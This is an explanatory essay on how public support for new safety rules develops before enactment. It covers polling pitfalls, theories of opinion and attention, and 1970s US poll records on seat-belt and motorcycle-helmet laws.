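# How public support for new safety regulation develops before it is enacted

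## What it means for the public to support a rule that is not yet law

Public support for a safety rule is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour it. A safety rule here is a law or regulation that limits what people or companies may do, to prevent injury, illness or some larger disaster. Examples include seat-belt laws, bans on smoking in bars and requirements that manufacturers test drugs before selling them. The public was doubtful about some of these rules before they passed, as early polls on seat-belt laws show. Others, mostly rules that bind companies, had majority support for years, but few people cared enough to press for them.

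Support for a rule is odd to measure before enactment because nobody has lived under the rule yet. Unlike a smoker who has been stepping outside for ten years, a smoker in a town that is still debating a smoking ban has to imagine what it would be like, usually in the few seconds that a survey question allows. How reliable the answer is depends on what the pollster asked, whom the pollster reached and how settled the person's view already was.

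### Four meanings of support

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that every new car must carry a device to keep it under the speed limit. A pollster could ask whether the government should do more to make roads safe. The answers would measure general support, which is approval of more regulation in principle, without asking respondents to accept any drawbacks. A different question could describe the device, say that it adds $300 to the price of a car, and mention the fine for disabling it. The answers would then measure specific support, which is approval of a particular rule along with its costs and penalties. A person can consistently say yes to the first question and no to the second, so a campaigner who cites the general figure as support for the device is overclaiming.

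Neither figure measures how much people care. Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues, and pollsters often measure it by asking respondents for their top priorities. The speed device might have 70% support and appear on almost nobody's list. Willingness to act is narrower still, meaning readiness to choose a candidate because of the issue, write to a legislator, give money or attend a hearing. Someone may rank road safety high and never do any of these things, perhaps because both candidates in the district hold the same view.

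Pollsters have long known that people can favour a policy without caring much about it. Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, quoted a 1944 chapter by Daniel Katz, who wanted polls to establish whether people held an opinion strongly enough to "vote for it or fight for it". According to MediaPost, Daniel Yankelovich's polling firm developed the four-question "Mushiness Index" in the early 1980s to distinguish firm opinions from soft ones. Most published polls still include no such questions.

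Moore tried a simpler test in New York City. He asked residents whether they favoured more bicycle lanes, then asked supporters how upset they would be if the city added none, and opponents how upset they were that the city was adding them. He counted people who were not upset as having no real opinion. By that measure, most New Yorkers had no real opinion, and the rest were split about evenly. Marist and Quinnipiac, polling at about the same time, asked only whether people were for or against the lanes. Both found overwhelming support, and only 6% to 7% of people had no view.

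Moore's test is probably too strict. A person may have a real but mild preference about bicycle lanes, and would vote that way in a referendum, without being upset to lose. Still, a politician would learn more from Moore's poll than from the other two about whether she could safely ignore the majority.

### Why the answers are soft

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that on most issues, most people answer a poll question from whatever reasons come to mind, rather than reporting an opinion they already hold. In this account, people carry around a mix of "considerations", meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, and many of these conflict. A question brings a few of them to mind, especially those that the questionnaire or recent news has just made prominent. A driver who thinks of a schoolmate killed in a crash will favour the speed device, but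 may oppose it if he thinks instead of the last time he overtook a lorry.

People often change their answers when a survey asks them the same question again. In an American survey of 1980, interviewers put the same questions to the same people in January and in June. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Overall percentages can stay steady even when many people change their answers, because the changes can cancel out, as they largely did in this survey. About half of the respondents changed their answer on whether to try to get along with Russia or take a tougher line, yet the share who favoured cooperation was about 41% in January and 43% in June.

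The order of questions can matter even more. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% were willing.

Some people will even give a view on a law that does not exist. The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about the fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975". According to HuffPost's *Beware*, between 20% and 40% of people offered opinions on this and similar laws that they could not have known about. In one experiment, offering the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share giving an opinion from 24% to 4%. HuffPost and the pollster YouGov repeated the exercise in 2013. Telling respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal the act split their answers by party,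 with 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreeing with him.

Such answers are not quite noise. *Fictitious issues revisited*, a later study of the same phenomenon, found that *Fictitious issues revisited*

 respondents did not answer by a mental coin flip. They worked out what the question probably meant and replied to that. Their answers may therefore carry some information about broader attitudes, such as trust in government, though none about the law. Real but obscure laws raise the same problem. The experiments in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* produced very different levels of support for the USA Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001, through simple changes in wording and answer options.

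Acquiescence bias is respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. Saris (2005) offers three explanations for it. Some people are agreeable by temperament, some defer to a researcher who seems to believe the statement, and some are saving effort. The bias inflates measured support for a new rule whenever the pollster asks whether people agree with it. Researchers can estimate the bias by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 70% of one half agree that new cars should have to carry the speed device, while 46% of the other half disagree that new cars should *not* have to carry it. Both figures are meant to measure the same support. If the urge to agree is equally strong in both halves, it raises the first figure as much as it lowers the second, so the best estimate of support is the midpoint, 58%, and the bias is 12 points.

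A short poll question about a proposed rule often names the danger and the remedy but omits the cost and the penalties, so respondents are less likely to think of those reasons to oppose it. Including them creates a different problem. In November 2010, an ABC News/Washington Post poll described full-body airport scanners, gave the arguments for and against, and found 64% in support and 32% opposed. Moore objected that this was hypothetical opinion, meaning what people might think if everyone had heard those arguments in those words. The objection is fair for a poll meant to describe current opinion, but hypothetical opinion may be more useful when a rule still has to pass a legislature, since opponents will bring up its drawbacks sooner or later.

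### Whom the pollster reaches

Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from the population, often from a list of home addresses. An opt-in panel is open to anyone who signs up, usually for a small reward. The American polling organisation Pew Research Center compared three panels of each type in 2021, checking their results against 28 benchmarks from sources such as government surveys. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gives the average error as 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in panels.

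Much of the extra error in opt-in polls seems to come from people who click through without reading. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, against 1% to 2% in the probability panels. People who say yes to everything will also say yes when asked whether they support a new law. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* concludes that questions designed to catch inattentive respondents do not fully solve the problem. However, Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's methods chief, said in the center's May 2026 *Q&A* that opt-in and probability polls may give similar results for the opinion of all adults on a given topic. Opt-in results for young adults are much less trustworthy.

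Probability samples also have problems. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the panel members sampled for a survey that June responded. Counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it lowers the response rate to 3%. The probability panels in the 2021 comparison also overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that they contain too many politically engaged people. This bias matters most when surveys measure willingness to act, which such panels are likely to exaggerate.

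### Has support really risen?

Imagine two polls a year apart, each of 1,000 randomly chosen adults, with identical wording. Support for the speed device is 60% in the first and 66% in the second. Random samples differ by luck, and the standard error is the typical size of that luck. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula for the difference between two independent polls, which here works out as

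√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 4.2 points. The 6-point rise is larger than that, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain it, but the data are consistent with a rise of anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

This calculation slightly understates the margin of error because it ignores weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that this widens the margin. If weighting doubled the variance in both polls, the margin would grow to about 6 points and the rise would barely exceed it. Slow change is even harder to detect. Each poll would need roughly 4,600 people to detect a rise from 60% to 62% with the same confidence, before any allowance for weighting.

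The formula also leaves out every source of error except sampling. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls in which the real margin was 6 to 7 points, about double what pollsters usually report. Two polls by the same firm with the same method will share some of that extra error, and the shared part cancels out when the polls are compared. This can't be assumed for polls by different firms.

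The rise also doesn't show why people changed their minds, whether they care more than before, or whether they will hold the same view next year. A net gain of 6 points could mean that 6% of people changed their minds, or that 20% began supporting the rule while 14% stopped. Several more polls with the same question would help show whether the support lasts. Only repeated interviews with the same people would show who changed their minds.

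All of this assumes constant wording. In *Excess Media Volatility*, Guenther compared Gallup's immigration polls, which have asked the same question for years, with the varied immigration polls that American news articles cited between 2000 and 2025. The apparent majority switched sides between consecutive polls 8% of the time in Gallup's series and 45% of the time in the polls from the articles. Most of the latter offered no middle answer, though 35% to 40% of Americans choose "present level" when Gallup offers it. Guenther calls the analysis a proof of concept, and an AI system did most of the data collection, so the exact figures are provisional. But false swings occur because the same person can favour both deporting criminals and admitting refugees, and so appear to change sides when the question changes. Smaller changes of wording also call for caution. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter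 how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew's question on AI has changed since 2021, although Pew reports a single trend.

### From a noticed problem to a vote

A rule usually passes through several stages before enactment, and pollsters can learn different things at each. First, people notice a problem. There is no rule to ask about yet, so polls can measure only concern, salience and general support. Then someone proposes a rule, and pollsters can ask whether people support it, although most respondents will be hearing of the idea for the first time. Once a legislator introduces a bill, the rule has a text, a cost, penalties, sponsors and opponents, and people can take their lead from politicians they trust. The final stage is a vote, in a legislature or a referendum. Many proposals stall along the way, and some return years later in another form.

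Public support can lead legislators to pass a rule in two ways. In the first, most people oppose the rule at first, but enough of them change their minds to form a majority in favour. In the second, most people favour the rule from the start, but few care enough to punish a politician for blocking it, and legislators act as more people become willing to do so. The percentage in favour may hardly change in the second case, so an observer who tracks only that figure will think nothing is happening until the law passes.

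Supporters need to insist on a rule because of how politicians weigh votes. Hill argues in *Frustrated Majorities* that candidates can be surer of winning people who care intensely, so they sometimes side with an intense minority against a majority that cares less. An industry facing a costly rule is often such a minority. Majority support is often not enough. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, and cites studies in which specific policies matched it only about half of the time. A larger majority also helps. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* found that, on seven prominent health and immigration issues, American states were more likely to bring policy into line with opinion when the majority was lopsided.

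Working out which path a rule took requires several kinds of evidence. Theories of opinion and attention predict when support should move and when it should stall. Long poll series with constant wording show how fast support moved, but seldom why. Researchers look for causes with quasi-experiments, which rely on an event such as an accident, or a difference between places, instead of random assignment. These can tie a shift in opinion to a cause if nothing else relevant changed at the same time. Histories of campaigns show what advocates and industries did as support rose or fell, though it is hard to separate the effects of the two sides. Survey experiments assign arguments or wordings at random, which establishes what caused a difference in support, but they usually measure it within minutes and without opposing arguments. Referendums and legislative votes come closest to showing actual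 support for a rule, because by then its costs are under discussion and the decision has real consequences.

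## Theories of how opinion and attention change before a law

Some theories of public opinion explain why people start or stop caring about a problem, and others explain why they change sides. Some of these theories predict that the public will soon lose interest after an accident, while others allow for a single accident to change policy for decades.

### Why attention comes and goes

The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" that has little to do with how bad the problem is at the time. The problem is often at its worst before the cycle starts, when only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the wider public, and people become confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. Their confidence fades as they learn what a solution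 would cost and how many people benefit from the way things are. Motorists, for example, cause much of the smog and want to keep driving. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, some avoid thinking about the threat, and others get bored. By this time, a dramatic event has usually drawn attention to another problem. For a long time afterward, interest in the old problem revives only in short bursts.

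Downs expected only some problems to go through this cycle. The candidates are problems that harm only a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and have causes that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They must also be dull, or have become so. Speeding fits well because few people lose a relative to it in any given year, many enjoy driving fast, and an ordinary crash is not national news.

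On this theory, attention rises abruptly and then fades, but Downs allowed the length of each stage to vary, which makes the theory hard to refute. Agencies that governments create at the height of interest tend to survive after attention fades. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which dated from the early "War on Poverty", still existed in 1972, when poverty was no longer a central public issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that organisational activity in the American government peaked at the same time as public concern or just after it.

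The cycle describes salience much better than it describes support. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern*, which reviewed a decade of American polls, found that support for environmental protection had lasted even though pollution had largely dropped off the list of problems people named as the country's biggest.

Fading attention matters less if a proposal is ready when attention arrives. The political scientist John Kingdon made this point in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, often because of a statistic or an accident. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested.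 The political stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and the "national mood" as politicians perceive it.

A major change becomes likely when the streams meet. An accident or an election opens a "policy window", and a "policy entrepreneur", who may be a legislator, an official or a lobbyist, uses it to present a proposal they already favour as the solution to a current problem. Suppose a speeding coach crashes and kills thirty children. If engineers have already tested a device that keeps vehicles under the speed limit, and the transport minister wants a measure to announce, a law could pass within months. If nobody has a workable device, there will probably be an inquiry but no new rule before the window closes.

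Kingdon's theory predicts that laws are prepared slowly and pass quickly, and that this can happen without a change in public support. It explains less about whether a law will last. It is also better at explaining laws than at forecasting them, because analysts tend to infer that a policy window was open from the fact that a law passed.

Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, look at longer periods, in which American policy barely changes for years and then changes dramatically. This pattern is usually called punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Congress can't attend to everything at once, so it leaves most subjects to small groups of committees, agencies and industry representatives. Such a group stays in charge as long as outsiders accept its view of the subject, for instance that nuclear power is a source of cheap electricity. When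 people complain, the group makes small adjustments and the complaints die down, a process called negative feedback.

Critics can break the group's control of policy by spreading a different picture of the issue, such as nuclear power as a danger to everyone living nearby. Other committees, courts and state governments then have a reason to get involved. Their hearings and rulings bring publicity, which attracts more critics. This positive feedback can destroy the old arrangement within a few years, which Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, call "subsystem collapse". An accident can speed up the collapse but does not have to start it. Press coverage of American nuclear power, for example, had turned hostile well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

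In this theory, too, attention eventually fades, but it leaves behind new agencies and rules, and officials who are independent of the industry. These become the next stable arrangement, so policy does not return to what it was before. If change comes in rare bursts, it is hard to forecast, because twenty years of failed bills are only weak evidence that next year's bill will fail.

### Following politicians

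Theories of attention do not explain which side people will take once they are paying attention. In Zaller and Feldman's account, people answer poll questions from whatever considerations come to mind. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that these considerations come largely from elites, meaning politicians, officials, journalists and experts. An elite cue is a signal from such a person, or from a party, that people use to decide what they think.

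To change someone's mind, a message has to reach that person, who then has to accept it. People who follow politics hear more messages. They are also better at noticing when a message clashes with their values or comes from the other party, so they reject more of them. The chance that someone changes their mind is the chance of hearing the message multiplied by the chance of accepting it after hearing it. Suppose a governor campaigns for the speed device. Voters of the opposing party might respond like this:

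| Attention to politics | Hear the message | Accept it, if they hear it | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| High | 95% | 20% | 19% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Zaller often expected people of middling attention to move most.

When the leaders of both parties back a policy, support should be highest among the people who follow politics most closely, whatever their party. When the leaders disagree, attentive voters follow their own party's leaders and move apart, and total support may hardly change. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. Early in the war, most leaders supported it, and so did the attentive public. Attentive liberals and conservatives split after the leaders did.

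Opinion can therefore change as fast as news of leaders' views spreads, and it can change back if leaders change their minds. A majority for a new safety rule is especially vulnerable if it formed before the parties took positions. The theory is hard to test because politicians also adjust to voters, so agreement between them does not show who influenced whom. Experiments that assign cues at random avoid this problem.

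### The public as thermostat

Zaller's public follows politicians, whereas Christopher Wlezien's pushes back against them. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, starts from polls that ask whether government should do more or less of something. The answer depends on how much people want and on how much they already have:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy that the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R, the relative preference that shows up in the poll, is P* minus P. Suppose the typical voter wants inspectors to visit each chemical plant ten times a year, and they currently visit six times. R is +4, so voters ask for more visits. If the government raises the number to nine, R falls to +1, although the voter's ideal is still ten. An explosion might then raise the ideal to thirteen and put R back at +4. If the government responds with fifteen visits, R becomes −2 and voters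 start asking for fewer. Wlezien thought only that some people want more than others, not that they have exact figures in mind.

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as the percentage of people who thought the government was spending too little minus the percentage who thought it was spending too much. For each 1% real increase in defence appropriations, R fell by 2.7 points, other things equal. R rose when Americans came to dislike the Soviet Union more, which fits the model if a greater threat raises P*. The defence analysis has only 15 annual observations, but the result held when he dropped the two years in which appropriations grew fastest.

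The response was much weaker for five areas of social spending, including health and the environment. There the measure fell by 0.18 points for each 1% increase in the combined budget. Except for welfare, people did not detectably react to the budget of the particular programme, perhaps because the news seldom covered it. A thermostatic response depends on people noticing the policy. Drivers will notice a device that slows their cars, but few people will notice a rule about valves in chemical plants, so the valve rule may provoke little reaction even if it is expensive.

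The model applies to questions about whether government should do more or less. After a strict law passes, fewer people will say that government should do more, and a careless reader could mistake this for regret about the law. A poll question about the law itself might show no decline in support.

The thermostat works even though most people know little about appropriations. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) suggest that people infer which way policy is moving from the president's party, then lean the other way. Americans know who the president is, and they know that Democrats generally want government to do more than Republicans do. Their example is Barack Obama's health reform, which the public saw as liberal because a Democratic president championed it, even though its central requirement, that people buy insurance, came from the conservative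 Heritage Foundation.

The shortcut works only where the parties regularly disagree. Atkinson and colleagues, who use 27 opinion series covering at least 40 years each, therefore apply the thermostat model only to partisan issues such as taxes and business regulation. On these issues, opinion moves against the president's party and returns when the other party takes over. The parties seldom disagree about space travel or national parks, so a change of president gives people nothing to react to, and opinion on such issues shows no lasting trend. On a few issues that involve a cultural shift, mainly equality for Black Americans, women and gay people, opinion moves in one direction for decades as individuals change their minds and younger generations replace older ones.

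On a partisan issue, polls can swing without anybody changing their mind. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) imagine that a third of voters want more government than either party offers, a third want less than either, and the rest want something in between. If everyone must choose between "more" and "less", 33% say "more" under one party and 67% under the other.

Real swings are much smaller. In the 2018 paper, opinion on business regulation moved away from the president's party by an average of 0.41 points a year, or about 3 points over two terms. Of 21 partisan series, 20 moved in that direction, though only about half did so by a statistically significant amount. The shifts on gun control and the environment were not significant, nor were those in any of the ten series on issues that had divided the parties only occasionally. Support for equality rose by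 about four to seven points per decade regardless of who was president. Coggins and colleagues sorted the issues partly by judgement, and they describe the results as illustrations of a pattern more than formal tests.

A forecaster using this scheme has to decide what type of issue a safety rule is. Smoking bans might belong with the cultural shifts, if each generation grows up with less smoke around it. Rules for companies look more like business regulation. The classification can also change, because a rule that neither party cares about may become partisan once one of them adopts it.

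### Cascades and hidden views

Speaking at a public meeting is riskier than answering a pollster, and the risk depends on how many others speak. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) assigned each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, on the edge of a riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough to bring in the person with threshold 1. Those two rioters bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still break a window, but nobody would join in. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second,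 although the two crowds are almost identical.

The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people acting at step t, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. The process stops when r stops changing.

Less contrived crowds can be just as sensitive to small differences in people's thresholds. Granovetter modelled 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25, and varied the standard deviation. As it rose towards 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increased to about 6. Just past 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. He also considered random crowds of 100 from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. Each crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody who will start a riot, and a 51% chance of ending with one rioter or none.

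Some residents will speak up for a smoking ban only after enough others have, and this threshold varies from person to person. This makes the public response hard to forecast. One town can have a packed hearing and another an empty one, even if their average opinion is the same. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could easily miss a gap in the thresholds that decides the outcome. Thresholds are also hard to measure before people act. A forecaster who thinks a cascade is possible, in which people who speak up prompt others to join, should give a sizeable probability to both a small response and a very large one, even if the average of the two is unlikely. Early counts of people who have acted openly may be more informative than another poll.

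Outcomes in the threshold model are sometimes predictable, because some distributions of thresholds give much the same result after small changes. In a test that Granovetter describes, David Dozier estimated thresholds in 18 Korean villages and used them to predict how many women would adopt family planning in five others. His predictions were more accurate than those from standard methods when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, though some of that information would not have been available in time for a real forecast. The model is of little use when most people would act whatever others did, or would never act. It probably applies better to campaigning than to private answers to a pollster.

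Thresholds are even harder to see when people misrepresent what they want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, people weigh the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the social penalty for doing so. If most others seem to hold the opposite view, the penalty is high, so they keep quiet or pretend to agree. Either response makes the majority look larger to everyone else. An arrangement that most people dislike can therefore survive for years, then collapse quickly, because each person who speaks out lowers the penalty for the next. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised so many people.

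An office worker who hates cigarette smoke but says nothing while the boss smokes is a minor example of this. If many workers are like her, support for a smoking ban will seem to appear suddenly once a few people complain, even though private opinion has hardly changed. Anonymous polls should detect some of this hidden support beforehand, if respondents believe their answers are anonymous.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, apply similar reasoning to fear. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a vivid event, some people say they are worried. Others who know little about the danger take this as evidence and become worried too, which persuades still more people, so the worry of many may rest on what a few saw. Some join in without being convinced,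 because they want approval or fear criticism. All this talk makes examples easier to recall, so the danger seems more likely and people keep talking about it. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade.

Activists, companies and officials sometimes try to start an availability cascade by publicising the right cases. Environmental groups did this with Love Canal, a toxic waste site in New York State, and business groups do it with enormous damages awards when they want limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein also list the campaign against smoking as an example. They accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to a neglected danger. But the publicised danger may not be real, and without correction the resulting mistakes "may last indefinitely". They therefore wanted to insulate civil servants from public pressure and give people easy access to scientific information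 about risks.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticise Sunstein's broader case for leaving risk regulation to expert cost-benefit analysis. They argue that disputes about risk are partly about whose cultural values the law should endorse, which expert analysis ignores. If they are right, alarm should spread easily among people whose values make the danger plausible and stall among the rest. Kuran and Sunstein's theory is partly consistent with this, since it allows for cascades within a single group.

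### What should happen after an accident

Suppose the coach crash raises support for the speed device from 60% to 72% and triples the share of people who call road safety a top priority. The theories imply different outcomes two years later.

| Theory | If no law has passed | If a strict law has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Few people still call road safety a priority | The same, but the agency enforcing the law survives |
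| Multiple streams | The window has closed, and the proposal waits for another | No firm prediction |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Little has changed, unless critics have brought in new committees or courts | The law lasts, and other rules may follow |
| Elite cues | Support depends on what party leaders said after the crash | The same |
| Thermostat | Demand for more regulation is still high, if the crash raised the preferred level | Demand for more regulation has fallen |
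| Availability cascade | Fear and support stay high while people keep talking about the crash | The same |

The issue-attention cycle and the thermostat theory are compatible, because the first concerns people's priorities and the second concerns how much regulation they want. The thermostat, cascade and Zaller theories differ on what keeps support high. In the thermostat theory, unmet demand for regulation is enough. In the cascade theory, support stays high only if people keep talking about the issue, and in Zaller's theory, only if leaders don't turn against the rule.

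A decline in support does not by itself show which theory explains it. American attitudes shifted after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, but weekly surveys cited by the Voter Study Group showed that the shift had mostly disappeared by January 2021. News coverage and protests had declined by then, which suggests fading attention. But political debate about the protesters had also become more polarised, which could have caused the same decline under Zaller's theory.

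A better test would compare states that passed a strict law after the crash with states that did not. If demand for more regulation fell only where a law passed, the thermostatic model would be the best explanation. If it fell equally everywhere, fading attention would be the more likely cause. The states should have had similar poll results just after the crash, because those with the strongest reaction are the most likely to legislate.

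Pollsters could also break the results down by party and by attention to politics. A decline mainly among attentive supporters of one party, soon after its leaders opposed the device, would point to elite cues. Pollsters could look for hidden views by comparing anonymous answers with what people say in front of their neighbours. If open support surged while anonymous support stayed at 60%, the crash would have changed what people were willing to say more than what they wanted. Polls are less useful for testing punctuated equilibrium, which requires checking whether the committees, agencies and courts that took up road safety after the crash are still dealing with it several years later.

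## Poll records: seat belts, helmets and smoking bans

A seat-belt law applies to almost every adult, and most of them have to obey it several times a day. People can easily picture the nuisance, but the benefit is protection in a crash they will probably never have. American pollsters were asking about such laws by 1973, eleven years before any state passed a general one. Their results are hard to compare because they asked different questions, and because carmakers or the federal government paid for several of the surveys.

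### The interlock backlash

The federal government required seat belts in new cars from 1968 but did not require drivers to wear them, and most didn't. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first law requiring people to wear them in December 1970. In 1973 and 1974, American legislators introduced about 50 similar bills in 27 states, encouraged by a federal promise of extra highway money for states that passed one. All of the bills failed except one in Maine that covered only school buses, according to *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts* (Bigelow, 1979), a report by the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

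Meanwhile, the federal Department of Transportation tried to achieve the same result with a device. It required cars built after 15 August 1973 to have an ignition interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. In February 1974, 76% of people in the new models wore belts, a rate as high as in most countries with a belt law. But between 15% and 40% of the interlocks malfunctioned, and many of the belts were uncomfortable. In an interview for *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020), the law professor Jerry Mashaw said that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor dismissed. Congress ended the requirement in 1974, and the interlock was replaced by a warning light and a buzzer that could sound for no more than eight seconds. By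 June 1975, belt use in the 1974 models had fallen to 43%.

The backlash against the interlock also hurt belt laws. During the interlock debate, members of Congress complained about "Big Brotherism", an objection that applied equally to a belt law. In August 1974 Congress also refused to fund the rewards it had promised the states. When NHTSA staff later asked state safety officials about the prospects for a belt law, the officials said the interlock had undercut any compulsory approach. They reported a general assumption that "the public is simply not ready".

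Letters to Congress are a poor guide to public opinion because angry people write more of them. Gallup's polls are better evidence, and they found that Americans' opposition to a law that would fine people $25 for not using a seat belt rose from 71% in 1973 to 78% in 1977. These figures come from *The Fraud of Seat-Belt Laws* (2002), an attack on the laws that quotes Gallup's reports and was published by FEE, a libertarian think tank. The rise is probably too large to be sampling luck, and Wlezien's thermostat model would predict it after the interlock. However, Congress also restricted drivers in another way in those years, by imposing a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour during the oil embargo that began in 1973.

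State legislators introduced about 40 more belt bills in 1975 and 1976. The only one to pass, in Wisconsin, prohibited the state's motor vehicle department from requiring belt use. Oregon came closest to making belt use mandatory. Supporters there had worked on a bill for three legislative sessions over six years, and had the backing of the governor and the major newspapers. They began the final debate in the state's House of Representatives with 23 of the 31 votes they needed, and won the rest after getting special permission to show a film about road deaths in the chamber. Then letters opposing the bill appeared in newspapers, giving the impression that the public was against it, and it died in a Senate committee. Bigelow reports that supporters could answer every objection except the claim that people have a right to take the risk themselves.

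### A majority that depended on the fine

In February 1975, the Highway Users Federation found that 41% of Americans favoured state laws requiring seat belt use and 49% opposed them. Only four in ten of the supporters, or about 16% of the public, also accepted a $25 fine.

The polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White found less support in 1976, in a survey of 1,815 households that the carmakers' trade association paid for. When asked whether they would find it acceptable if their state enacted and enforced a belt law, 64% of drivers said no and 30% said yes. The wording probably explains at least part of the 11-point drop in support from the previous year's poll, because "enforced" brings police officers and fines to mind, and "acceptable" is a different test from "favour". In answer to an earlier, open question, 40% of drivers said that a law would cause them to wear a belt, and 35% that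 it would infringe their rights. Only 8% volunteered that they would break the law or feel like breaking it. Compliance might therefore have been better than the 64% suggests.

NHTSA's *1979 Survey of Public Perceptions on Highway Safety* (1979) found that 52% of about 1,500 drivers favoured a seat belt law for everyone and 47% opposed it, whereas Gallup had found 78% opposition two years earlier. Nearly half of the supporters in the NHTSA survey favoured the law "somewhat" rather than "strongly". Many people who mildly favour a law in principle would presumably turn against it once a pollster mentions a fine.

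The same drivers were far more supportive of laws to protect children. A law requiring special safety seats for children under five had 84% support, and a belt law for people under 18 had 60%. Even among drivers who never or almost never wore a belt, 81% favoured the child-seat law. So the main objection was to the government protecting adults from their own choices, rather than to belts or regulation in general. Tennessee had passed a child-restraint law in its 1976–77 session, although amendments weakened it by letting an older person hold the child instead. By early 1986, all 50 states had child-seat laws, while most still had no belt law in effect for adults.

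Support also varied with drivers' own habits. Of the drivers who wore belts more than half the time, 77% favoured a law for everyone, compared with 41% of the others. The first group was small, and when observers checked cars on the road in 1978, only 14% of drivers were wearing belts. Most Americans would have had to change their behaviour to obey a belt law, which very likely affected their answers.

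### Helmet laws spread and then retreated

Motorcycle helmet laws had a much easier start. Under the Highway Safety Act of 1966, states that failed to adopt federal safety standards, including one on helmets, could lose 10% of their federal highway construction money. Forty states passed helmet laws within three years, 21 of them in 1967, 16 in 1968 and three in 1969. By comparison, states took from 1967 to 1973 to adopt a common standard for drunk driving, although the federal government could have used the same penalty there.

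Bigelow says that most motorcyclists never liked the helmet laws. At first they were unorganised, though the motorcycling press opposed the laws from the beginning. Much of the vocal opposition started in California, which had many motorcyclists and had not passed a helmet law by 1979. A group called ABATE, short for A Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments, spread from there to other states. Its members and other riders wrote to legislators, testified at hearings and held demonstrations where many rode without helmets. They had little success in getting laws repealed until 1976.

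In 1975 the federal government began proceedings to penalise California, Illinois and Utah, the three states without a full helmet law. The states and motorcycle riders appealed to Congress, which in May 1976 barred the Department of Transportation from requiring states to adopt or enforce helmet laws. Within about two years, 27 states had repealed or weakened theirs. "If they want to kill themselves, let them!" was a typical comment from state legislators.

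Helmet laws had been in force for seven to ten years by then, but that had not made them safe from repeal. Many states had probably passed them more from fear of losing money than because voters wanted them, and that fear disappeared in 1976. The laws also burdened only motorcyclists, who cared a great deal, while few other people had a reason to defend the laws. Bigelow judged that the opponents' influence exceeded their numbers, which suggests that repeal did not require the general public to change its mind. The opponents were an intense minority of the kind Hill describes in *Frustrated Majorities*, though they overturned a law instead of blocking one.

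Supporters of belt laws took the helmet repeals as a warning. But a belt law covers nearly everyone, so both anger about it and the habit of obeying it might be more widespread than with helmet laws.

### Where the 65% comes from

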